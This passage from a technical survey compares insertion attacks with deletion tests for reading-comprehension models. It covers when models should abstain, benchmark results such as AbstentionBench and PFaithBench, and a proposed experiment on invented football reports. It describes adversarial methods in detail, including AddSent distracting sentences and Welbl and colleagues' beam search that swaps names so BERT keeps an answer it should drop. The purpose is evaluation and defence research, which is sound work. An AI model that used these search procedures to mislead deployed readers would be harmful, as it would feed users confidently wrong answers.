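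Two related studies measured human performance. Feng and colleagues had people answer questions with most of the words removed. The people did badly, but a low F1 score doesn't show whether they would have preferred to abstain. Rajpurkar and colleagues let people abstain when they measured human performance on SQuAD 2.0. Workers saw a whole article with answerable and unanswerable questions shuffled together, and either highlighted an answer to each question or marked the question as unanswerable. Human F1 on the test set was 89.5.

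So people can follow the strict standard fairly well when they know about it. The instructions told the workers to expect some unanswerable questions in every paragraph. The 89.5 is also a group score, from a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Ties were broken in favour of answering, which makes the group slightly less inclined to abstain than its members. Every paragraph was intact, so the result shows that people can recognize a question that doesn't fit a text, but not what they do, without instructions, when a sentence has been deleted from a story.

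A better experiment would use two groups of people, one told to use only the text and the other told to give their best answer. If both groups abstained on an item, it would be safe to count "unknown" as the correct answer for that item. If the second group mostly gave the original answer, a model that did the same without instructions would be behaving like a person.

### How SQuAD 2.0 made abstention scorable

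The extractive models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 output a probability that the question is unanswerable, along with probabilities for the possible answers. A model abstained if the probability of "unanswerable" exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set to whatever value gave the best F1 on the development set. Their choice of threshold therefore partly determines how often a model abstains. For example, a model that puts the probability at 0.4 abstains if the threshold is 0.3 and answers if it is 0.5.

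A model that always abstained would have scored 48.9 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, because a correct abstention gets full credit. The best model at the time scored 66.3, while a model of the same design scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, where every question officially has an answer. Later models closed most of the gap between the two datasets, so these figures are now useful mainly as evidence about the questions.

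The plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0 were effective distractors. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act. For both people and models, roughly half of the wrong answers on unanswerable questions were exactly the plausible answer the question's author had in mind.

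Such questions proved much harder than automatic ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same model with three kinds of unanswerable question:

| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|
| A program pairs a real question with another paragraph from the same article | 83.0 |
| A program swaps names, numbers and antonyms in a real question | 89.6 |
| Crowd workers write the question | 67.6 |

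Deletion is an automatic method too. It changes the passage and keeps a question that someone asked in good faith, whereas the SQuAD 2.0 workers kept the passage and wrote a question to be unanswerable. Deletion also gives each question a matching version with the evidence intact, which SQuAD 2.0 doesn't have.

The relation between question and text also differs. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Of these, 69 conflicted with something in the paragraph, for example by using an antonym or another name, or set a condition that nothing there satisfied. For another 24, the paragraph implied no answer, which is what a successful deletion produces. The other seven were answerable after all. A model could do well on most of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by detecting a mismatch, but a deletion usually removes the answer without creating a mismatch.

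Deletion also doesn't guarantee that the passage still contains a plausible wrong answer. If the deleted sentence contained the only date, a model could abstain from a "when" question just by checking the passage for dates. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention an earlier, automatically built dataset in which 65% of the unanswerable examples had this weakness.

One of their 24 questions is "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" The paragraph says only that some researchers concluded in 2011 that this bacterium caused the Black Death. The answer "Alexandre Yersin" is historically correct but would score zero. A large language model can make this mistake, although the extractive models from 2018 could not.

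### The knowledge that stays behind

Deleting a sentence from the passage doesn't remove the fact it states from what a model learned in training. If the model still answers correctly, it may have remembered the answer, guessed it, or inferred it from the remaining text, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tests fact-checking systems with the evidence withheld. It does not count a verdict given without evidence as an unambiguous error, because the model may have reached it from memory.

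Joren and colleagues show how often this kind of answer is correct in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds text for a model to answer from. That text often lacks the answer. They call the context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists, given the information in the text. The definition doesn't refer to the original answer, so the football report without Daniel's goal is still sufficient, with Collins as the answer.

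The definition is also demanding. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer "What country does Ali live in?", because there is a Paris in Texas, although most people would answer "France" from that sentence alone. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether each text was sufficient to answer the question, and its labels were 93% accurate on 115 examples that people had labelled. When the text was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. The researchers read examples to find out why. Some were yes/no questions, where a guess has an even chance, and others offered a limited choice, such as which of two bands has more members. In others, the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question asks who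 first voiced the character whose series includes a certain Mickey Mouse video game. The text says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey in cartoons, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

The researchers think that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. That can't fully account for them, because many remained after the researchers excluded the questions that a model also got right with no text. An incomplete text can apparently supply one missing link, or cue knowledge that the question alone doesn't.

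*Load-Bearing Context* tries to avoid the problem by using puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which nobody should be able to answer from general knowledge. A solver sees sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, works out the rules, and translates new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is", and two of the questions need that word, so they should be unanswerable without that example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was indispensable in this sense.

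Three frontier models attempted the shortened puzzles with explicit instructions to abstain if the information was insufficient. They rarely abstained and often still answered correctly. Memory seems a plausible explanation, since the puzzles date from 2010 to 2025 and any of them could have been in the training data. A solver may also be able to rebuild a missing word from parts that appear in other words. The method doesn't account for this because it treats each word as a unit, so the study describes its criterion as approximate. It does not determine why the models answered correctly.

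### Three controls

Comparing the shortened passage with no passage at all gives a baseline for memory and guessing. *CLADE* (2026) does this with pages from which it deletes the sentence containing the answer. It measures the page's effect as

effect = abstention rate with the page − abstention rate without any page

Three models of seven or eight billion parameters abstained more often when given a relevant page shortened to leave out the answer than when given no page. Across 481 questions, the average increase was 28.5 percentage points.

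The models reacted less when the page still contained part of the answer. In a second kind of edit, *CLADE* replaced the answer with a broader category, such as "bacterial pneumonia" in place of a specific type, and abstention rose by only 14.7 points. In one multiple-choice example, all five models tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia, with a confidence of up to 1.00, although the type was no longer on the page.

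In a check on 120 questions, the models answered in their own words from these vaguer pages, and none named the exact answer. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 45% of the answers gave the broader category. The remaining text supports that answer, and a careful person would often give it too. The models couldn't choose it in the multiple-choice format, which offered only specific answers. A test that accepts only "unknown" would count it as an error.

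The two studies of added pages seem to conflict. Joren and colleagues found that retrieved text lowered abstention from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of their retrieved texts contained the answer, so part of the drop was appropriate. The page in *CLADE*'s comparison never contained the exact answer.

Another control is to alter the facts. ConFiQA, a set of questions introduced in *Context-DPO* (2024), replaces an entity in a true statement and builds a passage around the false version. If the passage said that someone other than Spike Lee made *Do the Right Thing*, a model that answered "Spike Lee" would be relying on memory. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B with both true and altered facts. They gave it each question twice, first with the key information and then without it, and checked whether it answered the first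 time and abstained the second. It made both decisions correctly for 75.7% of questions with true facts and 69.7% with altered ones. When its answer also had to be correct, the scores fell to 70.7% and 34.8%.

With altered facts, the model was about as good at deciding when to answer, but its answer was wrong about half the time, most likely because it often gave the true fact from memory. Altered facts can therefore reveal answers from memory, but they don't prevent them. They also create a conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge, which an ordinary deletion doesn't. Stories about invented people and places avoid this conflict as long as they are new, since published stories such as CoQA's may have ended up in training data.

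The easiest control is to tell the model to use only the text and to abstain if the answer isn't there. This instruction determines which column of the earlier table applies. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) got models to rely more on a passage by rewording the question, for instance to ask for the opinion of the passage's narrator.

How well an instruction to abstain works depends on what replaces the evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question and had them state whether they would answer or abstain, so that nobody had to interpret a vague reply. The passages supported the answer, supported it less well, lacked it, or contained a plausible wrong answer in its place. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the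 evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The misleading condition is difficult, though, because a passage that names the wrong person does support an answer, and a reader with no other information would give it.

Small changes in wording also affect how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied the text before the question and kept the evidence neutral. A confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points. A user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41.3 points, perhaps because the model replied that it could not confirm the claim and the scoring counted this as abstention. Nemotron's rate stayed near zero whatever the wording. An abstention rate measured with a single prompt therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

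### Newer models with insufficient evidence

Several benchmarks now test abstention in large language models. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stay faithful to a passage that is incomplete, inconsistent or contrary to common sense. According to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the benchmark, 2,400 of the items have a relevant passage that lacks the necessary detail, and the correct reply is "unknown". One passage gives the number of people driving alone in 2009 but the number sharing cars only for 2015, and the question is which group was larger in 2009. This is one of the hard cases, because a person who knows anything about commuting would guess solo drivers with some confidence.

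According to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025), chat models often gave confident wrong answers when the passage lacked the answer, and the performance gap ranged from 13.6% to 68.4% across models. Ming and colleagues report that larger models were not necessarily more faithful.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Many of these have nothing to do with missing text, such as questions with false premises or without an agreed answer. In the part closest to deletion, the researchers took mathematics and science problems that give some information before the final question, then removed everything except the question. A word problem might become "How many apples does she have left?"

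In the most extreme deletions, no text remains to support an answer. People would predictably decline to answer, since they wouldn't remember the answer and a guess would be silly. Models still answered, and some invented the missing numbers and calculated a result from them.

Two reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This held even for mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved their accuracy on answerable problems. The working often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

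Model size made almost no difference in *AbstentionBench*. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped, without causing many needless abstentions. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. The models tested include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind the best systems of late 2026.

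More recent results come from Zhang and colleagues, whose design is the closest of these to a deletion intervention. In their benchmark, PFaithBench, the two passages for each question differ only by a minimal edit to the key information. The benchmark measures over-answering, which is how often a model answers without the evidence, and over-abstention, which is how often it abstains with the evidence present. A third score is the share of questions for which the model makes both decisions correctly, so a model that always answers or always abstains gets zero.

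The study covers 39 models from families whose developers publish the weights. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, in percent. The last column also requires the answer to be correct. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both decisions right | Both right and answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 7.7 | 60.7 | 49.5 |
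| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 | 57.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9 | 18.1 | 66.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not thinking | 27.9 | 6.4 | 66.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 |

Most of the 39 models answered too often. Olmo-3-7B and the thinking version of Qwen3.6-27B each got both decisions right 41.7% of the time, but they tended to make opposite errors. The Olmo model abstained on nearly half of the questions that could be answered from the passage, while the Qwen model answered more than half of those that couldn't. On a deletion test without the intact passages, Olmo-3-7B would look like the best model in the table.

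The study tested twelve of the Qwen models both with and without thinking. Thinking increased over-answering in ten of them, often by more than 20 points, which agrees with *AbstentionBench*. The clear exception is Qwen3.5-9B. Thinking reduced its over-answering from 32.1% to 17.3%, and with thinking, it has the best overall scores in the study. Long reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to abstain.

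Questions that need several facts were harder. Gemma-4-31B answered 38.8% of them without the evidence, compared with 20.0% of questions that need only one fact. Removing one of several facts leaves more related text that a model can use to guess.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the over-answering to memory, which they measure as the share of questions the models answer correctly without the evidence. That share includes lucky guesses, so it is an upper limit on memory. All 39 models are open, so the results may not apply to the strongest closed models, although the three frontier models in *Load-Bearing Context* also rarely abstained.

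All of these tests treat a question as either answerable or not. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* points out that a real question can be partly answerable, in which case a model should answer that part and abstain on the rest. If a story says only "after work he goes to a park", a person asked when and where Alan goes after work would give the place and admit to not knowing the time.

### Noticing that text is missing

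Declining to answer is a different ability from noticing that text has been deleted. A reader of "Alan works in an office" can tell that it doesn't say where Alan goes after work, without knowing that a second sentence ever existed. Conversely, a film fan may notice an obvious gap in an article about *Do the Right Thing* and still name Spike Lee from memory.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether a model notices that text is missing. The model gets an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and must list the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and sets of code changes. For poems, the prompt describes a student who recites from memory and may have skipped some lines. The score is an F1 over the listed lines, so a model can't succeed by repeating the whole original.

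| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |

A person with both documents side by side could find the missing lines slowly but almost perfectly. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Fu and colleagues also added lines from *Harry Potter* to the poems and code, at the same rate as they had deleted lines, and asked three models to find the additions. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. Their scores for missing lines were about 57 points lower on average.

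Some of that difference may come from the material, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem and a missing line of verse does not. Fu and colleagues suspect a deeper cause, that a missing line leaves no words for the attention mechanism to weigh. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. The result fits their explanation, but a placeholder also marks exactly where a line is missing, which would help a human proofreader too.

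The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. When the gap is long, a model can copy one continuous stretch of the original, but when the gaps are scattered, it has to stop and start. A deletion intervention typically removes one or two sentences, and the model isn't given the original, so it can't compare the two. The only sign of the deletion may be a break in the text, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to or the stray word "park." at the end of Alan's story.

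## The case for scoring the two tests separately

A single robustness score that covers added and deleted text alike would be convenient. The argument against it goes like this:

1. An insertion attack requires a model to keep its answer, and a deletion intervention requires the model to give its answer up.
2. The tests have different goals. An attack looks for text that fools a model but not a person, while a deletion intervention checks whether models and people change their answers alike.
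3. A model can pass either test and fail the other.
4. So neither score can stand in for the other.

The case for separate scores depends mainly on the claim that a model can pass one test and fail the other. A difference in the required response would not be enough to justify them, since SQuAD 2.0 reports a single F1 across questions that require an answer and questions that require an abstention.

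### Opposite errors

The opposite responses rule out a score for stability. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested natural language inference models for oversensitivity and undersensitivity, which they call fickle and obstinate errors. In one example, the premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. When "employee" replaced "employers" in the hypothesis, BERT still predicted entailment, with 99.5% confidence.

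After ordinary training, swapping in synonyms changed BERT's label in 36.6% of attacks, and swapping in an antonym left the label wrongly unchanged in 57.5%. The label therefore stayed the same in 63.4% of the synonym attacks and 57.5% of the antonym attacks. Averaging those two figures would be meaningless because an unchanged label is correct in the first test and wrong in the second.

### Different goals

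According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, an attack succeeds when a model changes its prediction but a person would not, whereas deletion intervention isn't meant to trick anyone. The two kinds of test also differ in how edits are chosen. AddSent tries up to five sentences on a model and keeps the most damaging one. A deletion intervention makes one edit per question, and the annotators marked the text to delete without knowing how any model would respond.

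An AddSent score therefore estimates how well a model performs when someone is trying to mislead it, while a deletion score estimates how well it performs when the text happens to lack some of the evidence. This difference is a good reason not to compare the sizes of the two scores.

The difference in goals is a weaker reason to score insertion and deletion separately, because the goals are not tied to the operations. AddOneSent adds a sentence without any search. For tasks like machine translation, Jia and Liang suggested searching in the other direction, by altering a text's meaning and keeping the alterations that leave the output the same. Someone could build an insertion test and a deletion test with the same goal, and it would still be unclear whether one score could replace the other.

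### Two invented models

Two simple models show that scores on the two tests can differ. Both are tested on 100 questions, each with a passage that contains one rationale. In the insertion test, someone adds a distracting sentence, and the correct answer stays the same. In the deletion test, someone removes the rationale without replacing it, so the correct reply is to abstain.

The first model answers from memory. It learned 80 of the answers in training, guesses wrongly on the other 20, and ignores the passage.

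The second model matches words. It finds the sentence that contains the most words from the question and takes its answer from there. If no sentence contains more than half of the question's words, it abstains. The question "Where does Alan go after work?" has four words once "where" and "does" are left out. Treating "goes" as "go", "works" as "work" and "Alan's" as "Alan", the model behaves as follows:

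| Passage | Best-matching sentence | Words shared | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | He goes to a nearby park after work. | 3 of 4 | park |
| Distracting sentence added | Alan's brother goes to a gym after work. | 4 of 4 | gym |
| Rationale deleted | Alan works in an office. | 2 of 4 | Abstains |

Suppose the rationale is the best match for 80 of the 100 questions, and the model answers the other 20 from a wrong sentence. If the distracting sentence is a better match than the rationale in 70 of the 80 cases, the model gets ten questions right. When the rationale is deleted, no other sentence shares enough words with the question in 72 of the 80 cases, so the model abstains. In the other eight, it answers from another sentence. It also repeats its 20 wrong answers, because the sentences they came from are still there.

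The table gives the number of correct replies out of 100, and adds a third model that always abstains.

| Model | Original | Distracting sentence added | Rationale deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Matches words | 80 | 10 | 72 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two models are equally accurate on the original passages, and each does well on the test that the other fails. We can't infer a model's deletion score from scores of 80 on the original passages and 80 on the insertion test. The deletion score could be 0 for the memory model, or 100 for a model that reads carefully but missed 20 questions for some other reason.

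The model that always abstains has the best deletion score of the three, but it is useless, which shows only in its scores on passages that contain the answer. A fairer comparison counts only the questions each model first answered correctly. The memory model first got 80 right, and it still answers all 80 correctly after insertion and abstains on none after deletion. The word matcher also got 80 right, but it answers only 10 of them (12.5%) correctly after insertion and correctly abstains on 72 (90%) after deletion. For the model that always abstains, both shares are 0/0 because it never answered a question correctly.

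Averaging the insertion and deletion scores gives 40 for the memory model, 41 for the word matcher and 50 for the model that always abstains. The average ranks the useless model first and puts two models with opposite faults only one point apart. A stricter single score would count only the questions that a model gets right in all three versions. The memory model and the constant abstainer would then both get 0, and the word matcher at most 10. This score works as a pass mark, but a developer couldn't tell from a 0 whether the model ignores the passage or always abstains.

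### Real models with similar faults

Invented models prove only that the scores can diverge. The closest real case to the memory model is DynoNet, a dialogue system that Niu and Bansal tested. Two copies each hold a private list and exchange messages to find the one entry that both lists contain. The copies succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced every word in the messages except entity names with random words, the success rate was 95%. Even with the names scrambled too, it was 82%, because each copy can also see the other's guesses.

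DynoNet ignores nearly all of the words in a message, so it would pass almost any test that rewords the message and requires the same behavior. But its behavior also wouldn't change if someone added a "not".

A model's result on one kind of test doesn't determine its result on the other, though. A second system, VHRED, which answers technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system, failed most tests of both kinds. Paraphrasing the user's messages cut its F1 on technical verbs from 5.94 to 4.25, while adding negations barely changed it (6.06). (Every system scored low on this task.) The negations did change VHRED's replies, but reversing a message's meaning had only about as much effect as swapping some neighboring words. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the replies scored 0.69 after a negation and 0.71 after a swap.

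### One fault behind both failures?

The invented models fail for different reasons, but real models might fail both tests for the same reason. Jia and Liang blame their results on overstability, the failure to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the deletion results. They suggest that a model asked "What color was X?" looks for a color word near a mention of X. Such a model never checks whether a sentence answers the question, so it would accept a distracting sentence about color, or whatever color word was left after a deletion. If this is right, the two tests measure the same fault, and one score might be enough.

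Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, provide some evidence for the matching account of insertion attacks. They estimated how much each question word contributed to a model's answer, using a method called integrated gradients. The method starts from a blank question x′ and moves gradually to the real one, x, adding up the effect of each input xᵢ on the probability F of the answer along the way:

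IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full question). The contributions add up to the total change in probability. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 with a blank question and 0.9 with the full one, the contributions sum to 0.8. A word with a contribution near zero had little effect on the answer.

One SQuAD question asks "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?" The word "Super" contributed little to the model's answer, and an added sentence about who took whose place after "Champ Bowl XXV" made the model answer incorrectly. In a question about Victoria's rank in Australia, "Australia" contributed a lot, and an added sentence about New Zealand had no effect. When the researchers put "Australia" back into the added sentence, the model answered incorrectly.

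They then checked 1,000 AddSent examples that the model, which predates BERT, had originally answered correctly. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that was important to the model, 63% of the attacks failed. Otherwise 40% failed. Attacks therefore work better when they change words the model was ignoring, although 37% worked even when an important word was missing. Jia and Liang had also found that attacks were less likely to succeed when the original passage closely matched the question. The question shared a run of four words with the passage in 41.5% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble resisted the attack, compared with 21.0% of those where the attack succeeded.

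This evidence ties insertion failures to ignored words in the question. Input reduction exposed the same fault when "Broncos" turned out not to matter. Mudrakarta and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that answers questions about images, and it kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every question word except "color". The link to deleting text from the passage is less direct, because a model that ignores "Super" could still abstain when no sentence mentions Kubiak.

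### Overstable matching, oversensitive predictions

Welbl and colleagues class the same insertion attack as a test of oversensitivity. In their conclusion, they call models "overly stable" for repeating an answer when a question's meaning has changed. They use both terms to describe the final prediction, whereas Jia and Liang describe an earlier step, in which the model evaluates how well a sentence matches the question.

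Let m(s, Q) be the model's rating of sentence s as a source for an answer to question Q. The model answers from the sentence with the highest rating, or abstains if no rating reaches a threshold t. Let r be the rationale and d the distracting sentence.

- The model fails the insertion test when m(d, Q) > m(r, Q).
- It fails the deletion test when some sentence other than r has a rating of at least t.

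Overstability is a property of the rating m, which should fall sharply when "ABC" changes to "NBC" but hardly falls. Oversensitivity is a property of the prediction, which should stay the same when d is added but changes because m is too stable.

Both conditions contain m, but the insertion test compares d with r, and the deletion test compares the remaining sentences with t. It is reasonable to suspect a shared cause, because a model that gave low ratings to every sentence that doesn't answer the question would rate d below r and every sentence left after a deletion below t. But the deletion score can also change on its own. If the word matcher had no threshold, its matching would be just as bad as before, but it would answer "office" after the deletion in the Alan story instead of abstaining. Over the 100 questions, it would still score 80 on the original passages and 10 on the insertion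 test, while its deletion score would fall from 72 to 0.

Real models may not work in two separate steps, but the example shows that two scores can have a common cause without one being a substitute for the other. The deletion score also depends on how readily a model abstains, which an insertion attack on answerable questions doesn't measure.

### Does a successful attack predict a response to deletion?

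A brief remark by Chaturvedi and colleagues counts against scoring the tests separately. They write that it is "reasonable to expect" a model that was successfully attacked to be sensitive to deletion intervention. They don't explain why, but presumably they think a model that changes its answer when one sentence is added will also change it when the evidence is deleted.

An added sentence can't change the answer of a model that answers from memory, so a successful attack shows that the passage influenced the answer. But that influence may come entirely from the added sentence, so the attack doesn't show that the original answer depended on the rationale.

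A model could answer every "where" question with the last place mentioned. On the Alan story, it would answer "park". Adding "Brian goes to a gym after work" would change its answer to "gym", so the attack would succeed. Deleting the rationale and putting the answer back at the end, as Chaturvedi and colleagues did, leaves "Alan works in an office. park." The model would still answer "park", so it would show no response to the deletion even though the attack succeeded.

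The remark is true of a model only if its original answer came from the rationale and nothing left in the passage leads it to the same answer. On the Alan story, the word matcher meets both conditions, while the model that picks the last place meets neither. Even a model that meets both may switch to another wrong answer instead of abstaining.

The remark and the theory of a shared fault also lead to opposite predictions. If sensitivity is a general trait, models that fail insertion attacks should tend to pass deletion tests. If loose matching causes both failures, models that fail one test should tend to fail the other. Neither Jia and Liang nor Chaturvedi and colleagues ran the other's test on their own models, so their results can't show which prediction is right. Finding out requires both scores for each model, which is a practical reason to report both.

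### What the usual comparison mixes together

The obvious comparison sets a model's AddSent score beside its score on a deletion intervention. Besides the operation and the required response, the two tests differ in whether anyone searched for the most damaging edit. All three can vary independently, and existing studies cover most of the combinations:

| Required response and choice of edit | Insertion | Deletion |
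|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer, no search | AddOneSent | Cutting off a CoQA story after the rationale |
| Keep the answer, search for the worst edit | AddSent | Input reduction as an attack on text classifiers |
| Change the answer, no search | "Almost" in the football reports | Deletion intervention |
| Change the answer, search for the worst edit | None of these studies | Input reduction on SQuAD questions |

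AddSent and deletion intervention are in different columns and different rows, so a gap between their scores has at least three possible explanations.

The search alone can account for a large gap. Choosing the worst sentence instead of a random one lowered the average F1 of Jia and Liang's four main models by another 12 points. Welbl and colleagues measured the same effect for edits that should change the answer. They replaced names in SQuAD 2.0 questions, asking, for example, when Tuvalu rather than the United States withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord. An attack succeeded if BERT gave its original answer with even higher probability. With 32 candidate names and a single replacement, attacks succeeded on 34% of the questions. A larger search against the same model, with up to 256 candidates at each of up to six steps, raised this to 54.7%. Both figures are somewhat too high, since only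 84 of a sample of 100 successful attacks were valid.

Chen and colleagues searched for both fickle and obstinate errors in the same model, which removes one of the differences. However, their search could replace every word with a synonym but only one word with an antonym, so the gap between 36.6% and 57.5% is hard to interpret.

A few comparisons isolate a single factor, or come close. Cutting off a CoQA story after the rationale and deleting the rationale both remove text, but only deleting the rationale should change the answer. RoBERTa-large coped with the cut-off stories but not with the deleted rationales, so missing text in itself was evidently not its problem. The "almost" and deleted-sentence versions of the football reports have the same correct answer and differ only in whether text was inserted or deleted.

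### An experiment that separates the three factors

The football reports would be a good basis for a full experiment. Schlegel and colleagues' templates give each report six events in six sentences, and a researcher knows the correct answer after every edit. The players are invented, so no model can have memorised the match. The question is again who scored the farthest goal, and in the original report Daniel did, from 26 metres. Each edit in the table adds or removes one sentence.

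| | Daniel is still correct | Collins becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add "Linda Burger hit the post from 31 metres." | Add "The referee disallowed Daniel's goal." |
| Deletion | Delete a sentence about a foul | Delete the sentence about Daniel's goal |

To test abstention, the researcher would use reports in which Daniel scores the only goal. Inserting text that disallows the goal, or deleting the text that reports it, would leave the question without an answer, so the correct response in both cases would be "unknown". The models would need the same training in when to abstain.

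To measure the effect of searching, the researcher would write each edited report in ten different wordings. This takes little work, since the templates can express a typical event in about 780,000 ways. One score would use a wording chosen at random, and another would use whichever of the ten the model did worst on. The unedited reports would also need ten wordings and both scores, because random mistakes alone lower a worst-of-ten score, as they lowered people's scores on AddSent.

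Each model would then have ten scores, two for the unedited reports and two for each kind of edit. Suppose a model gets 90% right on both kinds of edit that leave Daniel correct and 50% on both kinds that make Collins correct. That model has trouble giving up an answer, whether text was added or removed. If it instead gets 60% on both kinds of insertion and 90% on both kinds of deletion, it has trouble with added text. The first pattern would support separate scores for keeping and changing answers, and it would be wrong to call those scores "insertion" and "deletion".

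The researcher could use the same data to test the remark about successful attacks. Among the questions a model first answers correctly, the researcher would compare those it gets wrong after the sentence about Linda Burger is inserted with those it still gets right, and see whether deleting Daniel's goal changes the answer more often in the first group. With a few dozen models, the researcher could also check how well the insertion score predicts the deletion score after accounting for original accuracy. If the two were very closely related, it would be reasonable to run only the test that takes less work when evaluating similar models.

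Because the matches are invented, models can't answer from memory, so the tests can't detect a model that would ignore the passage if it knew the answer. Detecting such a model would require a second set of reports about real matches that the models saw in training.

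## Whether training for one test improves the other

Researchers have found that training a model for either insertion attacks or deletion tests can improve or worsen its results on the other. If a single fault makes the model fail both, training against one should help with the other. But training might instead teach a habit, such as keeping an answer or abstaining, that helps on one test and hurts on the other.

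### A search for questions that should lose their answer

Welbl and colleagues found the first effect in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. Their attack, which produced the question about Tuvalu, swaps words in a question until the passage no longer answers it. In one passage, Spanish forces attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT-large answers "San Mateo" with probability 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaces "Fort Caroline" in the question, it gives the same answer with probability 0.99.

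An altered question counts as a successful attack if

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

Here x is the passage with the original question, x′ is the same passage with the altered question, and ŷ is the model's original answer. This condition is stricter than undersensitivity requires. If BERT-large had given "San Mateo" a probability of 0.95 on the Oppenheimer question, the answer would be just as wrong, but the attack would not count as a success.

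A beam search looks for such questions:

1. The program takes a name in the question and tries up to η random replacements of the same type, so that one country replaces another. Its collection holds 5,126 names per type on average.
2. It runs the model on each altered question and keeps the five that give the original answer the highest probability.
3. It makes a further replacement in each of those five, for up to ρ rounds in all, and stops as soon as a question satisfies the inequality.

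A second version of the attack replaces other words with words of the same part of speech. For example, "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" The largest search used η = 256 and ρ = 6, which allows at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 runs of the model per question.

With that budget, name swaps had a 54.7% success rate, excluding questions on which the model abstained. Word swaps reached 95% but often produced bad questions, such as "Who built the monks?" In samples of 100 successful attacks, 51% of the word swaps were valid, compared with 84% of the name swaps. If those shares hold throughout, valid name swaps exist for about 46% of questions (0.84 × 54.7) and valid word swaps for about 48% (0.51 × 95), so nearly all of the difference between the two success rates comes from invalid questions.

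An adversarial search can thus target undersensitivity as well as the oversensitivity that AddSent exposes.

The vulnerable questions suggest that the model often relies on the type of answer a question calls for. "What" questions, which give little indication of the type, made up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the others. The model also gave its original answers to vulnerable questions a lower average probability, 72.9% against 83.8%. RoBERTa did better, with an error rate of 34.5%. Since BERT-large failed on 90.7% of the questions that RoBERTa failed on, some of the cause probably lies in the questions or the training data.

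### Two defences and their cost

Welbl and colleagues tried two ways of training against the attack. Both add altered questions to the training data, treat abstention as the correct response, and give these questions a quarter of the weight of ordinary ones. Data augmentation uses random replacement names. Adversarial training searches for questions that fool the current model, using a small search with 32 candidates and one replacement.

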